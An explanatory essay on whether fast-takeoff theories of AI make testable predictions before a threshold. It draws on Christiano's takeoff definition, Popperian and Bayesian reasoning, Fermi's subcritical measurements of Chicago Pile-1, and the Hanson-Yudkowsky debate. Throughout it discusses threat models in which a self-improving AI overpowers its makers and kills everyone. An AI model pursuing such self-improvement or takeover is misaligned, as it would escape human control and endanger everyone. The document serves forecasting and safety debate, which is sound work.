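# Do fast-takeoff theories of AI forbid anything before the threshold, and should they be believed less if they do not?

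## Fast takeoff, criticality and what it means to forbid an observation

In forecasts of artificial intelligence (AI), a takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it. Forecasters disagree about how long a takeoff will last and what the world will look like when it begins. Some expect years of steadily growing AI impact beforehand, enough to transform the world economy. Others expect AI to pass a threshold and then improve so fast that earlier systems will have had no time to transform anything. Critics of the threshold view object that it seems to fit any run-up to the threshold, so nothing observed during that period could count against it. They conclude that it deserves less belief than a rival view that does describe the run-up.

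### Slow and fast takeoff

The usual test for telling a slow takeoff from a fast one comes from Paul Christiano's essay *Takeoff speeds* (2018). A takeoff is slow if world output doubles over some complete four-year interval before it first doubles within a single year, and fast if there is no such four-year interval. Even a slow takeoff would be much faster than current growth. Doubling in four years means growth of about 19 per cent a year, whereas Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* (2022) put the current doubling time of world output at about 25 years, or a little under 3 per cent a year.

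Christiano, an AI safety researcher, expects a slow takeoff. He argues that a slightly worse version of artificial general intelligence (AGI, meaning AI able to do the full range of human intellectual work) would be easier to work out how to make than AGI itself, and would change the world almost as much. He therefore expects someone to build the worse version first, with large effects on the world before AGI arrives.

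The test for a slow takeoff is easier to pass than it sounds. The post *A slow takeoff might still look fast* describes a scenario in which AI substitutes perfectly for human workers and its output triples every year. World output first doubles within a year when AI goes from matching human output to producing three times as much. If human output is fixed at 1, the total goes from 2 to 4 in that year. Four years before the total reached 2, AI output was 1/81 and the total was about 1.01. Output therefore almost doubles over those four years, and a little ordinary growth completes the doubling. Because this four-year doubling finishes before the one-year doubling starts, the scenario counts as a slow takeoff. Yet AI adds growth of roughly 2 per cent in the first of those years, then 7, 20 and 50 per cent, and 100 per cent in the year after. For most of the run-up, someone living in this world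 could not tell from the output figures whether takeoff would be slow or fast.

Writers use "slow" and "fast" takeoff in different senses. Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, as AI Impacts summarises it, called takeoffs lasting decades or centuries "slow", those lasting months or years "moderate", and those lasting minutes to days "fast". Much of what Christiano calls slow would be moderate on that scale. Another post, *"Slow" takeoff is a terrible term for "maybe even faster takeoff, actually"*, argues that people predictably hear "slow" as "a long time from now", which Christiano's test does not imply, and proposes "smooth" and "sharp" instead. The older words have stuck, and from here on they have Christiano's meaning.

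The best-known proponents of fast takeoff are Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Yudkowsky commented line by line on Christiano's essay in Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021), which also includes a long chat between the two. He expected the economy to keep growing at around 5 per cent a year until AI abruptly killed everyone. He was willing to predict that output would not double over four years before it first doubled within one, provided that an AI consuming the solar system in a few days counted as the one-year doubling. But he thought output was the wrong thing to watch, because regulation and slow adoption could keep even very good AI from raising growth, while an AI able to overpower its makers would not need regulatory approval.

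The fast-takeoff view rests on recursive self-improvement, in which AI improves AI and each gain speeds up the next. Yudkowsky compares this to criticality, the point at which a process sustains itself, as when each generation of neutrons in a nuclear pile is as large as the last. A pile just below that point has almost the same design as one just above it but behaves very differently. Christiano replies that mediocre self-improvement will come before great self-improvement. Yudkowsky agrees but thinks the gap might be a month, or an hour.

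Yudkowsky was very sure that no four-year doubling would come first, and the 2021 commentary calls its absence "massively overdetermined". Those who lean towards slow takeoff were less certain. Astral Codex Ten reported that Christiano, the leading gradualist, gave fast takeoff about one chance in three, and that forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus gave a 69 per cent chance that Christiano's four-year doubling would come first. Astral Codex Ten later described the dispute as partly between people around Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, who expect AI to rise gradually with many competing actors, and people around MIRI, who expect a sudden rise.

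### Prohibitions

Yudkowsky's position is a threshold theory: it puts its main predicted change after some threshold is passed. It does not require the years before to be empty. He guaranteed, in fact, that whatever happened, people would be able to look back over the history and find earlier systems that had foreshadowed the last one. This is the sort of remark that makes critics uneasy. During the 2021 chat Christiano said that the theory had wild things happening at the end and none beforehand, "so I don't know what's prohibited". (Yudkowsky had just asked what Christiano's own view prohibited in the near term.)

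The idea that a theory should forbid something goes back to the philosopher Karl Popper, who said in his lecture *Science: Conjectures and Refutations* (1957) that a good scientific theory "forbids certain things to happen", and that the more it forbids, the better. His model was Einstein's theory of gravitation, which implied that stars close to the sun in the sky would appear slightly out of place, by an amount astronomers could calculate beforehand and then measure on photographs taken during an eclipse. If the stars had not shifted, the theory would have been refuted. Popper contrasted this with the psychological theories of Freud and Adler. He imagined one man who pushes a child into the water to drown it and another who dies trying to save the child. Freud's followers could explain the first man's action by repression and the second's by sublimation, while Adler's could explain both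 by feelings of inferiority. Admirers of these theories saw their ability to explain opposite actions as a strength, but Popper came to think it was their main weakness.

A theory is falsifiable if it rules out some possible observation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* describes two refinements that matter for AI. It stresses that Popper wanted the criteria of refutation agreed beforehand, since people can explain almost any result after the event. It adds that he did not expect scientists to reject a theory in practice over one conflicting result, because measurements go wrong and observers are biased.

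By this standard fast takeoff is falsifiable. A four-year doubling of world output, followed by a one-year doubling, would refute it, because the definition excludes that sequence. The charge that it is unfalsifiable can therefore have force only for the earlier years, when both views expect AI to add little to output and the test cannot be used to distinguish them. Critics want to know what a believer in fast takeoff would be surprised to see in those years.

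Popper's criterion also does not show by itself that anyone should *believe* a theory less. He used it to separate science from non-science, and said explicitly that he was not asking when a theory is true. He thought Freud and Adler saw a good deal correctly, and he held that a theory that forbids more is, other things equal, less probable. Giving a theory less credence because it forbids nothing yet therefore requires some account of how credence should change.

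### How evidence moves credence

Bayes' rule is the standard account of how evidence should change belief. A theory's *prior* is its credence before the evidence comes in, and its *posterior* is its credence afterwards. The *likelihood* is the probability the theory gives to what was observed. The *Bayes factor* is one theory's likelihood divided by its rival's. Multiplying the prior odds between the two theories by this factor gives the posterior odds.

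Take a made-up case. Two theories, slow takeoff and fast takeoff, start level at 0.5 each, and for simplicity there are no others. Over the next few years AI progress will be either gradual or jumpy, by some measure that both sides have agreed. Slow takeoff gives gradual progress a probability of 0.9. Fast takeoff gives it 0.6, since a world with a great threshold ahead might well have some smaller ones on the way. Progress turns out to be gradual. The new credence in fast takeoff is

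(0.5 × 0.6) / (0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.9) = 0.30 / 0.75 = 0.4.

The Bayes factor is 0.9/0.6, or 1.5 in favour of slow takeoff, so even odds have become three to two. Gradual progress counts against fast takeoff even though fast takeoff does not forbid it and gives it a probability of 0.6, because slow takeoff gives it 0.9. Popper's language of prohibition is too coarse to describe this kind of evidence.

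If progress had been jumpy, the likelihoods would have been 0.1 for slow takeoff and 0.4 for fast, and credence in fast takeoff would have risen to 0.8. Before the observation, there was a 75 per cent chance that this credence would end at 0.4 and a 25 per cent chance that it would end at 0.8, which averages to the starting value of 0.5. For any theory and any evidence, the credence someone should expect on average after a test equals their credence before it. So if jumps would raise credence in a theory, their absence must lower it.

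Now suppose both theories give gradual progress a probability of 0.9. The Bayes factor is 1, so the probability of fast takeoff stays at 0.5 whether we see gradual progress or jumps. Astral Codex Ten described the real dispute as close to this. Christiano expects steady growth, Yudkowsky expects steady growth followed by sudden death, and "these worlds look the same until you are dead". If so, progress before the threshold is not evidence for or against fast takeoff. Christiano said in the 2021 chat that he could accept a disagreement with no early consequences, but that Yudkowsky should then not claim credit for having a worldview that predicts well.

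Small differences also add up. Suppose five successive years were each gradual, and each counted as independent evidence, with a probability of 0.6 under fast takeoff and 0.9 under the alternative. Credence in fast takeoff would then drop from 0.5 to about 0.12. In reality, one gradual year makes the next more likely on either theory, so the figure would be higher. How much higher depends on how much new evidence the later years add.

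Much therefore depends on whether 0.6 or 0.9 is the right number for fast takeoff. That can't be settled by arithmetic, so someone has to say what the theory leads them to expect, preferably before the results are in.

### The charge, and two ways to read it

With these terms the charge can stand as an argument.

1. A fast-takeoff theory puts its main predicted change after a threshold, and it is compatible with any course that AI progress might take in the years before.
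2. So no observation in those years would refute it.
3. Slow takeoff is a rival that does commit itself about those years: it expects AI to become gradually more useful, with growing economic effects.
4. A theory that runs no risk from the available observations deserves less credence than a rival that does run one and survives.
5. So fast takeoff deserves less credence than slow takeoff.

Most of the weight rests on premise 4, which has two readings.

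On one reading, the penalty applies before any evidence arrives. A theory that forbids nothing starts with a lower prior, say 0.2 where a theory that made more predictions would have had 0.5. If both theories then give gradual progress a probability of 0.9, seeing gradual progress leaves fast takeoff at 0.2. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) apply something like this penalty in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, a recent and much harsher statement of the charge. They criticise a broader claim than fast takeoff, the case Yudkowsky and Soares make in the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that superintelligent AI would kill everyone. They do not ask for evidence from a superintelligence that does not yet exist, but they hold that a theory with no testable predictions about earlier systems is "functionally unfalsifiable", and that its forecasts are credible only if the theory has evidence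 behind it.

Their illustration is a colleague who brings homemade cookies to the office, either out of generosity or as a plot to poison everyone. Both explanations predict the cookies about equally well, so people who eat the cookies must be relying on their priors. That is right, but the poison plot has a low prior because poisoners are rare, not because it makes no predictions about cookies. Astral Codex Ten similarly argues that after a thousand miles of gently sloping plateau, the claim that a huge cliff lies just out of view needs more support than the claim that the slope continues. That argument also depends on a base rate, the rarity of cliffs, and it would apply just as well to a cliff theory that made many predictions. The lower-prior version of the charge needs the further claim that a theory should start with a lower prior because it predicts nothing about the near term.

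On the other reading, the two theories start with equal credence, and fast takeoff loses credence because slow takeoff gave a higher probability to what happened, as in the fall from 0.5 to 0.4. The loss can be much larger if fast takeoff is noncommittal. Suppose there are ten possible run-ups, and fast takeoff gives each a probability of 0.1, while slow takeoff gives one of them 0.9. If that one occurs, credence in fast takeoff falls from 0.5 to 0.1. Christiano argued along these lines in 2021 about Codex, OpenAI's new code-writing model. He guessed that its revenue would start somewhere below $10 million a year and then double annually. He understood Yudkowsky to think that anything could happen, and argued that someone who thinks so ought to be a little surprised "each time the boring thing happens".

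A defender of fast takeoff needs a different answer to each reading. If the objection is that the theory deserves a lower prior, the defender has to show that a theory that makes no near-term predictions can still deserve a fair one. AI's track record can't settle that. If the objection is that the theory should have lost credence as evidence came in, the answer depends on what it led people to expect and what then happened. The defender can argue that the observed run-up was as likely under fast takeoff as under slow takeoff, or that slow takeoff's predictions were less specific or less accurate than its supporters remember.

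Whether fast takeoff forbids anything before the threshold affects how much it should be believed. Defenders who say it makes no predictions about that period in effect admit that it spreads probability widely over what might be observed, which is a reason to believe it less. Defenders who reply that it predicted gradual progress all along can no longer say it made no predictions, or count each surprising jump as support. Critics face a similar difficulty. If they give fast takeoff a lower prior because it is compatible with everything, and then mark it down again because its vagueness yields a poor likelihood, they need to show that they have not penalized the same fault twice.

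## The Chicago nuclear pile: what could be measured before criticality

Yudkowsky's favourite example of a threshold is the first nuclear reactor, a pile of graphite and uranium that Enrico Fermi's group built in a squash court at the University of Chicago in 1942. In his 2021 exchange with Christiano, he asks whether an almost-critical pile existed before the first critical one, and answers, "Yes, one hour earlier." He adds that physicists had already built and tested other nuclear systems, but these gave hardly any net power. The group took measurements for more than a year before a pile went critical, and many of the readings survive, so the example can be checked.

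### How a pile approaches criticality

When a neutron splits a uranium nucleus, it releases more neutrons, some of which split further nuclei. The rest escape from the pile or are absorbed by the graphite, impurities or uranium that does not split. The multiplication factor, k, is the number of neutrons in one generation divided by the number in the generation before. *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*, the US government's official account of the bomb project, gives the example of 100 neutrons that lead to 105 new ones. Then k is 1.05 and the reaction sustains itself. If the original 100 lead to only 99, k is 0.99 and the reaction dies out.

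It dies out, that is, unless something keeps supplying neutrons. Uranium emits a few spontaneously, and experimenters can add a stronger source. Suppose the source supplies S neutrons in each generation. At any moment the pile holds the newest S, plus kS descended from the previous batch, k²S from the one before that, and so on. For k below 1 the total settles at

S(1 + k + k² + …) = S/(1 − k).

Below criticality, the pile amplifies its neutron source by a factor of 1/(1 − k), which is 10 at k = 0.9, 100 at 0.99 and 1,000 at 0.999. Physicists call this subcritical multiplication. The amplification rises so steeply near criticality that it is hard to extrapolate, but its inverse, 1 − k, falls to zero at criticality. An experimenter can therefore plot the inverse of the neutron count as the pile grows, extend the curve to zero, and estimate the size at which the pile will become critical.

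The same method works when operators bring a finished reactor towards criticality by pulling out rods that absorb neutrons. In a worked example from the US Department of Energy's *Subcritical Multiplication* (1993), the count is 50 per second with the rods fully in, 55 after two inches of withdrawal, 86 after six, 120 after eight and 500 after 12. A straight line through the inverses of the six-inch and eight-inch counts, both taken before the steep rise, reaches zero at about 13 inches, which is also where the full set of readings puts criticality.

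Yudkowsky is right that a pile just below criticality, with a multiplication factor of 0.999, behaves very differently from one just above it, at 1.001. Over 10,000 generations, a batch of neutrons grows about 22,000-fold at 1.001 and shrinks to about one 22,000th of its size at 0.999. With a steady neutron source, the pile at 0.999 settles at a fixed level, while the pile at 1.001 keeps climbing until something stops it. But the pile at 0.999 amplifies its source ten times as much as a pile at 0.99, so a neutron counter would show that it was close to criticality.

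### Measuring k in piles too small to work

The value of k depends on a pile's size as well as its materials, because a small pile loses a larger share of its neutrons through its surface. Physicists therefore also quote k for an imaginary pile of infinite size, from which no neutrons leak. If that figure is above 1, a large enough pile of those materials will work; otherwise, none will.

Fermi devised a way to find this figure from a column far too small to go critical. His group put a neutron source near the base and counted neutrons at several heights. The count fell exponentially with height, and leakage through the sides alone would make it fall at a known rate. A slower fall meant that fission was producing more neutrons than the materials were absorbing. For a column with square sides of length a, the working formula was approximately

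k = 1 + L²(2π²/a² − 1/b²),

where b is the height over which the count falls by a factor of about 2.7 and L measures how far neutrons travel before something absorbs them. An appendix to Fermi's report on the pile, Fermi (1952), in *Experimental Production of a Divergent Chain Reaction*, gives the numbers for column 18. Its effective width was 256.9 cm and L² was 712 cm². Had k been exactly 1, b would have been 57.8 cm. The group measured 62.7 cm, so k was 1.032.

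In autumn 1941 the group, then at Columbia University, built a column eight feet square and eleven feet high and got its first result, k = 0.87, according to *The Legacy of Fermi and Szilard*, a memoir by Anderson, one of the physicists who built the pile. Smyth reports that everyone agreed purer materials and a better arrangement would raise k, but nobody could be certain it would ever exceed 1. Purer uranium oxide raised it to about 0.98 in May 1942. In July a column gave 1.007, the first value above 1. Smyth records that Arthur Compton, who ran the Chicago laboratory, had already predicted a value between 1.04 and 1.05 if the group used highly purified materials and removed the air from the pile. By autumn the group had obtained 1.032 and 1.039 for oxide in two grades of graphite, and about 1.07 for uranium metal.

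The builders had experimental evidence five months in advance that a critical pile was possible. This did not show that one was practical, because at a reproduction factor of 1.007 the same theory calls for a ball roughly 20 metres across, compared with about 7 metres at 1.05. The later measurements determined what was practical to build, and the builders kept checking. The U.S. Department of Energy's *The First Reactor* (1982) counts thirty experimental piles below critical size before the final one.

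### Fifty-seven layers

Construction in the squash court began on 16 November 1942. Once the fifteenth layer was in place, the crews measured neutron activity at the end of every shift. Each night they also left a piece of indium foil near the centre of the pile, and in the morning they measured how radioactive it had become. They didn't need a separate neutron source because the uranium itself emitted enough neutrons for these measurements.

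Fermi had to correct the raw count for the pile's size. Even if k for an infinite pile had been exactly 1, the count at the centre would have grown with the square of the pile's radius, because there was more uranium around it. He therefore divided the square of the effective radius by the count. This ratio would stay constant if k for an infinite pile was 1, and fall to zero at the critical size if k was larger. The table gives a selection of his readings. Its last column is a cruder forecast than his, made by drawing a straight line through the ratio in that row and the one above.

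| Layers built | Foil count per minute | Radius² ÷ count | Straight-line forecast of critical layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 42 | 390 | – |
| 25 | 148 | 270 | 47.5 |
| 36 | 470 | 149 | 49.5 |
| 45 | 1,360 | 70 | 53.0 |
| 51 | 4,400 | 25 | 54.3 |
| 54 | 12,400 | 9.5 | 55.8 |
| 57 | no steady level | – | – |

The neutron count had risen about 300-fold before the pile went critical. If the ratio had stayed at 390, the count at layer 54 would have been about 300 instead of 12,400. When the pile was less than half built, even the straight-line forecast was wrong by only eight or nine layers, and it erred on the safe side by predicting criticality too early. Fermi's curve reached zero at about layer 56. The group added one more layer and stopped, and k was 1.0006 with all the absorbing strips removed.

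Anderson recalled knowing beforehand that his crew would complete the decisive fifty-seventh layer during the night of 1–2 December. In a 1965 interview (Groueff and Anderson), he said that the last readings that night "showed the predicted intensity". The U.S. Department of Energy history credits Fermi with predicting the critical point days ahead, "almost to the exact brick". The surviving table better supports a prediction accurate to the layer than to the brick, though accuracy to the layer is still very good.

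The estimates made before construction were less accurate. The group planned a complete sphere and surrounded it with a balloon-cloth tent in case they had to pump out the air to reach criticality, but they never needed to. Smyth reports that the pile went critical at three quarters of the height that the most cautious estimates required. Fermi concluded that the small columns had put k too low by 0.003 or 0.004. His figures imply that the columns would have led him to expect a critical radius of about 367 cm, while the finished pile, just past critical, had an effective radius of 355 cm. Most of the difference in height therefore came from caution in the design, since the theory overestimated the radius by only about 3 per cent.

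On 2 December Fermi had the last control rod drawn out in steps. At 10:37 a.m. he ordered it to the 13-foot mark, pointed to a place on the chart and correctly predicted that the pen would climb to there and level off. He made a similar prediction at each later step, correcting his estimates as he went. At 3:20 p.m. the rod came out another six inches and the count levelled off again. Five minutes later he ordered it out another foot and told Compton that this time the trace would keep climbing. The pile ran for 28 minutes and reached about half a watt.

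If Yudkowsky's "one hour earlier" refers to the last pile below criticality, it is too generous to his opponents, because that pile existed five minutes earlier. But Fermi's figures imply that k was already about 0.997 roughly a day before criticality, with three layers still to be added, and the group had been following its rise since the previous year, when it was 0.87.

### What the comparison supports

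Christiano infers that a slightly worse AI would have almost the same effect on the world. The pile is a sound counterexample because continuous improvement in a design can still produce a jump in what it does. A pile with nine tenths of its layers has almost none of the output of a finished one, and adding the rest changes its design very little. Yudkowsky makes much the same point about the Wright brothers, whose prototypes were not just slower versions of the Flyer.

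Fermi's theory nevertheless ruled out many observations before the jump. It would have counted against the theory if the ratio in the table had stayed constant after the columns had given values above 1, or if the pen had settled far from where he pointed. A physicist who believed that graphite and natural uranium could never sustain a chain reaction would have had to explain away the result from the July 1942 column and then the rising counts in November. Evidence with a large Bayes factor was therefore available well before criticality, all from piles that produced no useful power.

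An observer needed the right instruments to see any of this. *AI and the Big Nuclear Discontinuity* (Grace 2015) describes the analogy with the words "little happens until it reaches a critical mass". That is true of the pile's power, but its neutron counts rose before criticality. Someone in the squash court without a counter would have seen the same heap of black bricks before and during criticality, because half a watt spread through hundreds of tons of material is imperceptible. Someone with a counter but no theory would have noticed the readings rising faster and faster, and might well have worried, but could not have predicted the layer at which the pile would become critical.

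Grace mainly wants to keep readers from confusing two jumps. One is the change in a single pile as it passes criticality, which is the one that resembles recursive self-improvement. The other is the jump in explosive power between 1940, when nobody had made an explosive twice as strong as TNT, and 1945, when the best was 4,500 times as strong. That jump came mainly from replacing chemical energy with nuclear energy, and Grace sees no obvious counterpart in AI. The atomic bomb's sudden arrival is therefore not additional evidence that superintelligent AI will arrive suddenly.

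Yudkowsky and Soares have since told the story at length in *The Tale of Chicago Pile-1* (2025), on the If Anyone Builds It website, a companion to their book. The tale says the experiment was safe because Fermi had predicted the rules in advance, and that nobody understands AI even a fraction as well. It then imagines a pile built by scientists without his theory. A character named Salviati warns them that the sudden gains in power when bricks are brought together are the signature of a self-reinforcing process, and that they should worry more because they can't locate the threshold.

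This is a reasonable answer to anyone who demands a date or a capability level from a believer in fast takeoff, since a threshold can exist without anyone knowing where it is. But Salviati still relies on an early observation, that the bricks gave off more heat together than apart. Without it, there would have been much less reason for alarm. Even a rough theory of self-reinforcement, without an equation, implies some interaction below the threshold. For AI, some recent takeoff modelers look for this interaction in how much AI already speeds up AI research. Someone who expects no such sign is no longer using the pile as a model.

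The comparison also cannot justify as much confidence in fast takeoff as Fermi had in the pile on the last afternoon. He was confident because his predictions had been coming true for months. If AI has no equivalent of the neutron counter, the pile shows that a sudden change is possible but not how likely it is. Yudkowsky's near-certainty therefore needs other support, and in the 2021 commentary he relies heavily on the gap between chimpanzees and humans.

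A pile also differs physically from an AI that improves AI. The builders set the pile's multiplication factor, k, by stacking bricks, and the extra neutrons do not rearrange the bricks. The AI would be raising its own multiplication factor, so the final stretch could go much faster than a crew can lay graphite. This difference favours Yudkowsky because it would shorten any warning, although the warning would then appear in the speed of AI progress, which many people are watching.

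The other difference is how violent the crossing is. About 1 per cent of the neutrons from fission emerge late, some by as much as a minute, which slows the reaction near criticality. Fermi found that with one control rod a centimetre from its critical position, the reaction took about four hours to respond. With all the absorbers out, the count doubled roughly every minute. *The Tale of Chicago Pile-1* gives about 0.65 per cent above criticality as the point where a pile can sustain its reaction without the late neutrons, and the reaction can then run away too fast for anyone to respond. Fermi knew about this second threshold and stayed well below it. Nobody knows whether anything would slow AI as the late neutrons slow a pile, so the pile's gentle start is no evidence for a gentle takeoff. Its abrupt change in behaviour is also no evidence that AI would cross its own threshold within an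 hour.

### Engines with a missing part

Readers of the 2021 exchange tried to restate the disagreement using steam engines. In their version of Yudkowsky's view, a locomotive without its pistons or a critical valve provides no motive power, though people can push it along at perhaps one kilometre an hour. Once the missing part is fitted, it accelerates to a hundred. It passes through 20 kilometres an hour only on the way to full speed, so there is never a period when the world has locomotives with a top speed of 20.

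The obvious reply is that steam power did not arrive that way. Thomas Savery's and Thomas Newcomen's engines burned a lot of fuel for the work they did, and they could pump water but could not have moved their own weight. James Watt's engines were much more efficient. Locomotives came later, about a century after Savery. Anyone tracking engine efficiency over that period would have seen a long series of improvements, and people paid for the engines even when they were weak.

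Both descriptions are accurate, because they concern different kinds of precursor. Taking a valve out of a good engine shows how little a nearly complete design can do. Newcomen's engine was a complete engine of a poorer design, and it was worth buying. When Christiano expects a slightly worse AI to come first, he has something like Newcomen's engine in mind. Graphite and natural uranium had no poorer design that worked, since no arrangement of them gave useful power below criticality. Yudkowsky's nearly critical pile refutes Christiano only if the same is true of AI.

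Yudkowsky's side can also reply that the first AGI may well be feeble beside later ones, as Newcomen's engine was beside a locomotive, and still be powerful. The first atomic bombs were weak beside later weapons, but they destroyed cities. How much a feeble first version can do depends on the technology, so we can't infer it for AI from the history of steam. That history does show that a machine can have indispensable parts and still spend decades being slightly useful. Present AI systems are already useful, which makes them more like Newcomen's engine than like an unfinished pile. Believers in fast takeoff can accept that and hold that a further threshold lies ahead, in AI's ability to improve itself. But then they would need to measure that ability, since the usefulness of today's systems does not show how close the threshold is.

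## The Hanson–Yudkowsky debate and the tests proposed from 2008 to 2013

Yudkowsky argued at length for a threshold in self-improvement in late 2008, in a debate with the economist Robin Hanson on the blog Overcoming Bias. Hanson also expected machine intelligence to transform the economy, but he doubted that one AI project could get far ahead of all the others. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the posts. Also in 2013, Yudkowsky restated his side in a long paper with a plan for testing rival positions against history.

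### Hanson's case

Hanson began with an imaginary company, UberTool, that makes tools that help improve other tools. It keeps the improvements to itself and plans to continue until it can suddenly dominate most industries. He asked what would persuade an investor that this plan had even a tiny chance of working.

The closest real case Hanson knew of was Douglas Engelbart, whose team publicly demonstrated the computer mouse, hypertext and video conferencing in 1968. By 1962 Engelbart had seen that computer tools could improve one another unusually quickly, and he ran a skilled team on that principle for years. But he lost most of his funding in the early 1970s, and his tools had not made the team radically more productive, even at improving tools. Hanson concluded that a few key insights are rarely enough, because most tools also need thousands of small ones, which usually accumulate across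 a large community of builders and users.

Hanson also listed conditions that widen or narrow a winner's lead. Leads grow when quality depends on a few crucial choices, or when early wins make later ones easier. They shrink when firms share standards, need one another's products or leak information. Our form of life seems to have wiped out every rival form, but the gains from farming and industry were spread much more evenly. Hanson attributed this mainly to information leaking more easily. Yudkowsky accepted the list and added "recursivity", the speed at which a competitor's output feeds back into its own improvement. He thought that recursivity and cumulative advantage together explained why human brains took over the world while Engelbart didn't.

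Hanson, like Yudkowsky, did not predict a long, visible run-up to takeoff. *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky 2013) quotes a 2008 post in which Hanson counted four earlier jumps in growth: animal brains, humans, farming and industry. These had come "with little warning", and he expected the next to take a few years at most and to leave the economy doubling every week to month. That could easily happen without a four-year doubling first, so Hanson was not defending a slow takeoff in Christiano's sense. He and Yudkowsky disagreed mainly about whether one project or the whole economy would take off.

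### Folding the curve in on itself

Yudkowsky's argument separates whatever is improving from the process that improves it. Natural selection improved cats, but this did not make natural selection any better at improving them. Human brains have improved technology for thousands of years while staying much the same. An AI able to redesign itself would end this separation, because each improvement would also make it better at improving itself.

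Yudkowsky's post *Hard Takeoff* (2008) gives the simplest mathematical version. A constant investment with a constant return grows linearly, y = mt. If the returns are reinvested, the rate of growth is proportional to what has already accumulated, so dy/dt = my and y = e^(mt). Yudkowsky thought that combining a whole chain of such processes would make an AI's improvement either peter out or "go FOOM", the debate's name for a sudden takeoff, unless diminishing returns followed exactly the right law to produce something in between.

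One commenter objected that m can take any value, and that nothing in the equation divides slow growth from fast. A slightly more general equation, dy/dt = y^p with y starting at 1, shows how much of Yudkowsky's claim survives:

- With p = 1/2, y = (1 + t/2)². Growth never stops, but its percentage rate keeps falling.
- With p = 1, growth is exponential, with a constant doubling time.
- With p = 2, y = 1/(1 − t), which becomes infinite at t = 1.

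The system's behaviour does change at p = 1, so the idea of a threshold is sound. But a system below the threshold does not level off, and the equation does not set the unit of t, which could be an hour or a decade. Yudkowsky replied to a similar complaint that the speeds humans would find gradual are a small part of all possible speeds, so an AI would probably develop at a speed outside that range. Another commenter pointed out that people would do all the improving at first, possibly for many years, which would limit the AI to human speeds.

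The 2013 paper restates the question using the neutron multiplication factor, k. If k is below 1, growth in intelligence fizzles out. Suppose an AI puts in 1,000 units of work and gains only the natural logarithm of that, about 6.908 units. Reinvesting the gain raises the return to 6.915, and after that it barely changes. If k is slightly above 1, AI adds to growth as human inventors do now, a view Yudkowsky attributes to Hanson. If k is well above 1 and reinvestment is quick, the AI improves its own code or rents more computers without waiting for anyone to build a chip factory, and its intelligence grows explosively.

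Yudkowsky illustrated the explosive case with chips that double in speed every 18 months under human researchers. If the researchers themselves ran on the chips, the first doubling would take 18 months, the second 9 and the third 4.5, and the chips' speed would become infinite after 36 months. He did not trust these numbers, but he thought progress would have to speed up. Even this crude model forbids chips from continuing to double in speed every 18 months after computers have taken over the research. That prediction can be tested only as AI starts to do that work.

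### The evidence from hominid evolution

Yudkowsky's main evidence for high returns is the history of the human brain. If each improvement in intelligence had been ten times as hard as the last, evolution should have slowed down. But by his figures, the step from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus* took about 3.2 million years, and the step from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* took only 1.8 million.

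A second argument concerns brain size. The human brain uses about 20 per cent of the body's energy. If a mutation had let it do the same work on 19 per cent, and more thinking had brought little benefit, natural selection would have favoured the lower energy use and the brain would have shrunk. Instead, hominid brains grew to about four times the size of a chimpanzee's. Yudkowsky infers that better brain designs made additional brain tissue more valuable. He does not claim that a brain four times as large is four times as clever, since most of the difference in intelligence probably comes from the design.

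Selection for intelligence may have become much stronger towards the end, which would hide diminishing returns. Yudkowsky answers with two standard results. A mutation that raises fitness by a small fraction s has a chance of about 2s of spreading through a population, and takes about 2 ln(N)/s generations to do so in a population of N. Among 100,000 individuals, a mutation with a 3 per cent advantage has a 6 per cent chance of spreading and takes 768 generations. One with a 0.3 per cent advantage has a 0.6 per cent chance and takes about 7,700 generations. Evolution would therefore have almost stopped if the benefit of each mutation had fallen very far.

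These formulas give a lower bound on gains in fitness, which need not match gains in intelligence. Yudkowsky concedes that competition for mates might have rewarded slightly cleverer hominids disproportionately. Christiano later objected more broadly, according to Astral Codex Ten, that evolution was not selecting chimpanzees for science or technology, so small changes could bring large gains in both. AI companies do select for usefulness, he argued, and would take such gains as they became available. Yudkowsky agreed that this should make the curve for AI look "at least somewhat different".

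The fossil record is therefore good evidence against the view that every small gain in intelligence requires exponentially more hardware. It is much weaker evidence about what happens when an intelligence improves itself. No hominid ever did that, so the step to self-improvement depends on the folding argument.

### What each side expected beforehand

In *Hard Takeoff*, Yudkowsky expected a sharp break once an AI understood AI theory well enough to rewrite a standard textbook on it, though he allowed that a cascade of improvements might begin earlier. He also thought a sudden increase in computing power, such as a bigger rented cloud, could push a slowly improving AI into rapid improvement. A commenter replied that waiting for an AI able to rewrite a textbook might give years or decades of warning, but Yudkowsky's own forecast remained qualitative.

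In 2013 Yudkowsky predicted that any self-improving mind would either get stuck without outside help or break through into an intelligence explosion. He noted that all existing AIs were stuck, so the first half of his prediction "seems to be coming true". He deserves almost no credit for this, because Hanson expected the same.

Yudkowsky guessed that the trigger for a takeoff lay somewhere between an improved version of existing self-optimising programs and an AI as able as the mathematician John von Neumann, running fast and in parallel. Researchers kept trying new combinations of intelligence and computing power, and none had set off a takeoff. He applied Laplace's rule of succession, which gives the next trial a 1/(n + 2) chance of success after n failures. After eight failures, the next attempt has a 10 per cent chance, but the chance that at least one of the next ninety succeeds is still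 about 91 per cent. On this reasoning, uneventful progress is evidence against an imminent takeoff, but it lowers the probability of an eventual one only slowly.

The paper also contains a clear prohibition. Yudkowsky wrote that he would be astonished if engineers who had taken eighty years to build an AI with the intelligence of *Homo erectus* then needed another ninety to reach *Homo sapiens*. In a footnote, he added that if this happened anyway, he would conclude that the engineers had matched *Homo erectus* by some method that did not generalise, as chess programs match humans at chess. That conclusion would leave most of his theory intact.

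He committed to very little about the period just before takeoff. The paper leaves open whether early growth would be smooth or jerky, and lists "What do AIs look like just before they go FOOM?" among the questions unlikely to get good data. It is more specific about the kind of AI industry that would go with each type of takeoff. The table summarizes its two extreme cases, the second of which is closer to Hanson's view.

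| | One project takes off | The whole economy takes off |
|---|---|---|
| AI designs | Too varied for projects to exchange much | Similar enough to trade content and code |
| Research | Leading projects keep most of it secret | Developers sell or publish most of it |
| Number of leading projects | Small | Very large |
| Source of an AI's gains | Mainly its own work | Mainly everyone else's |
| Lead over the runner-up | Widens greatly near the end | Stays small as laggards catch up |

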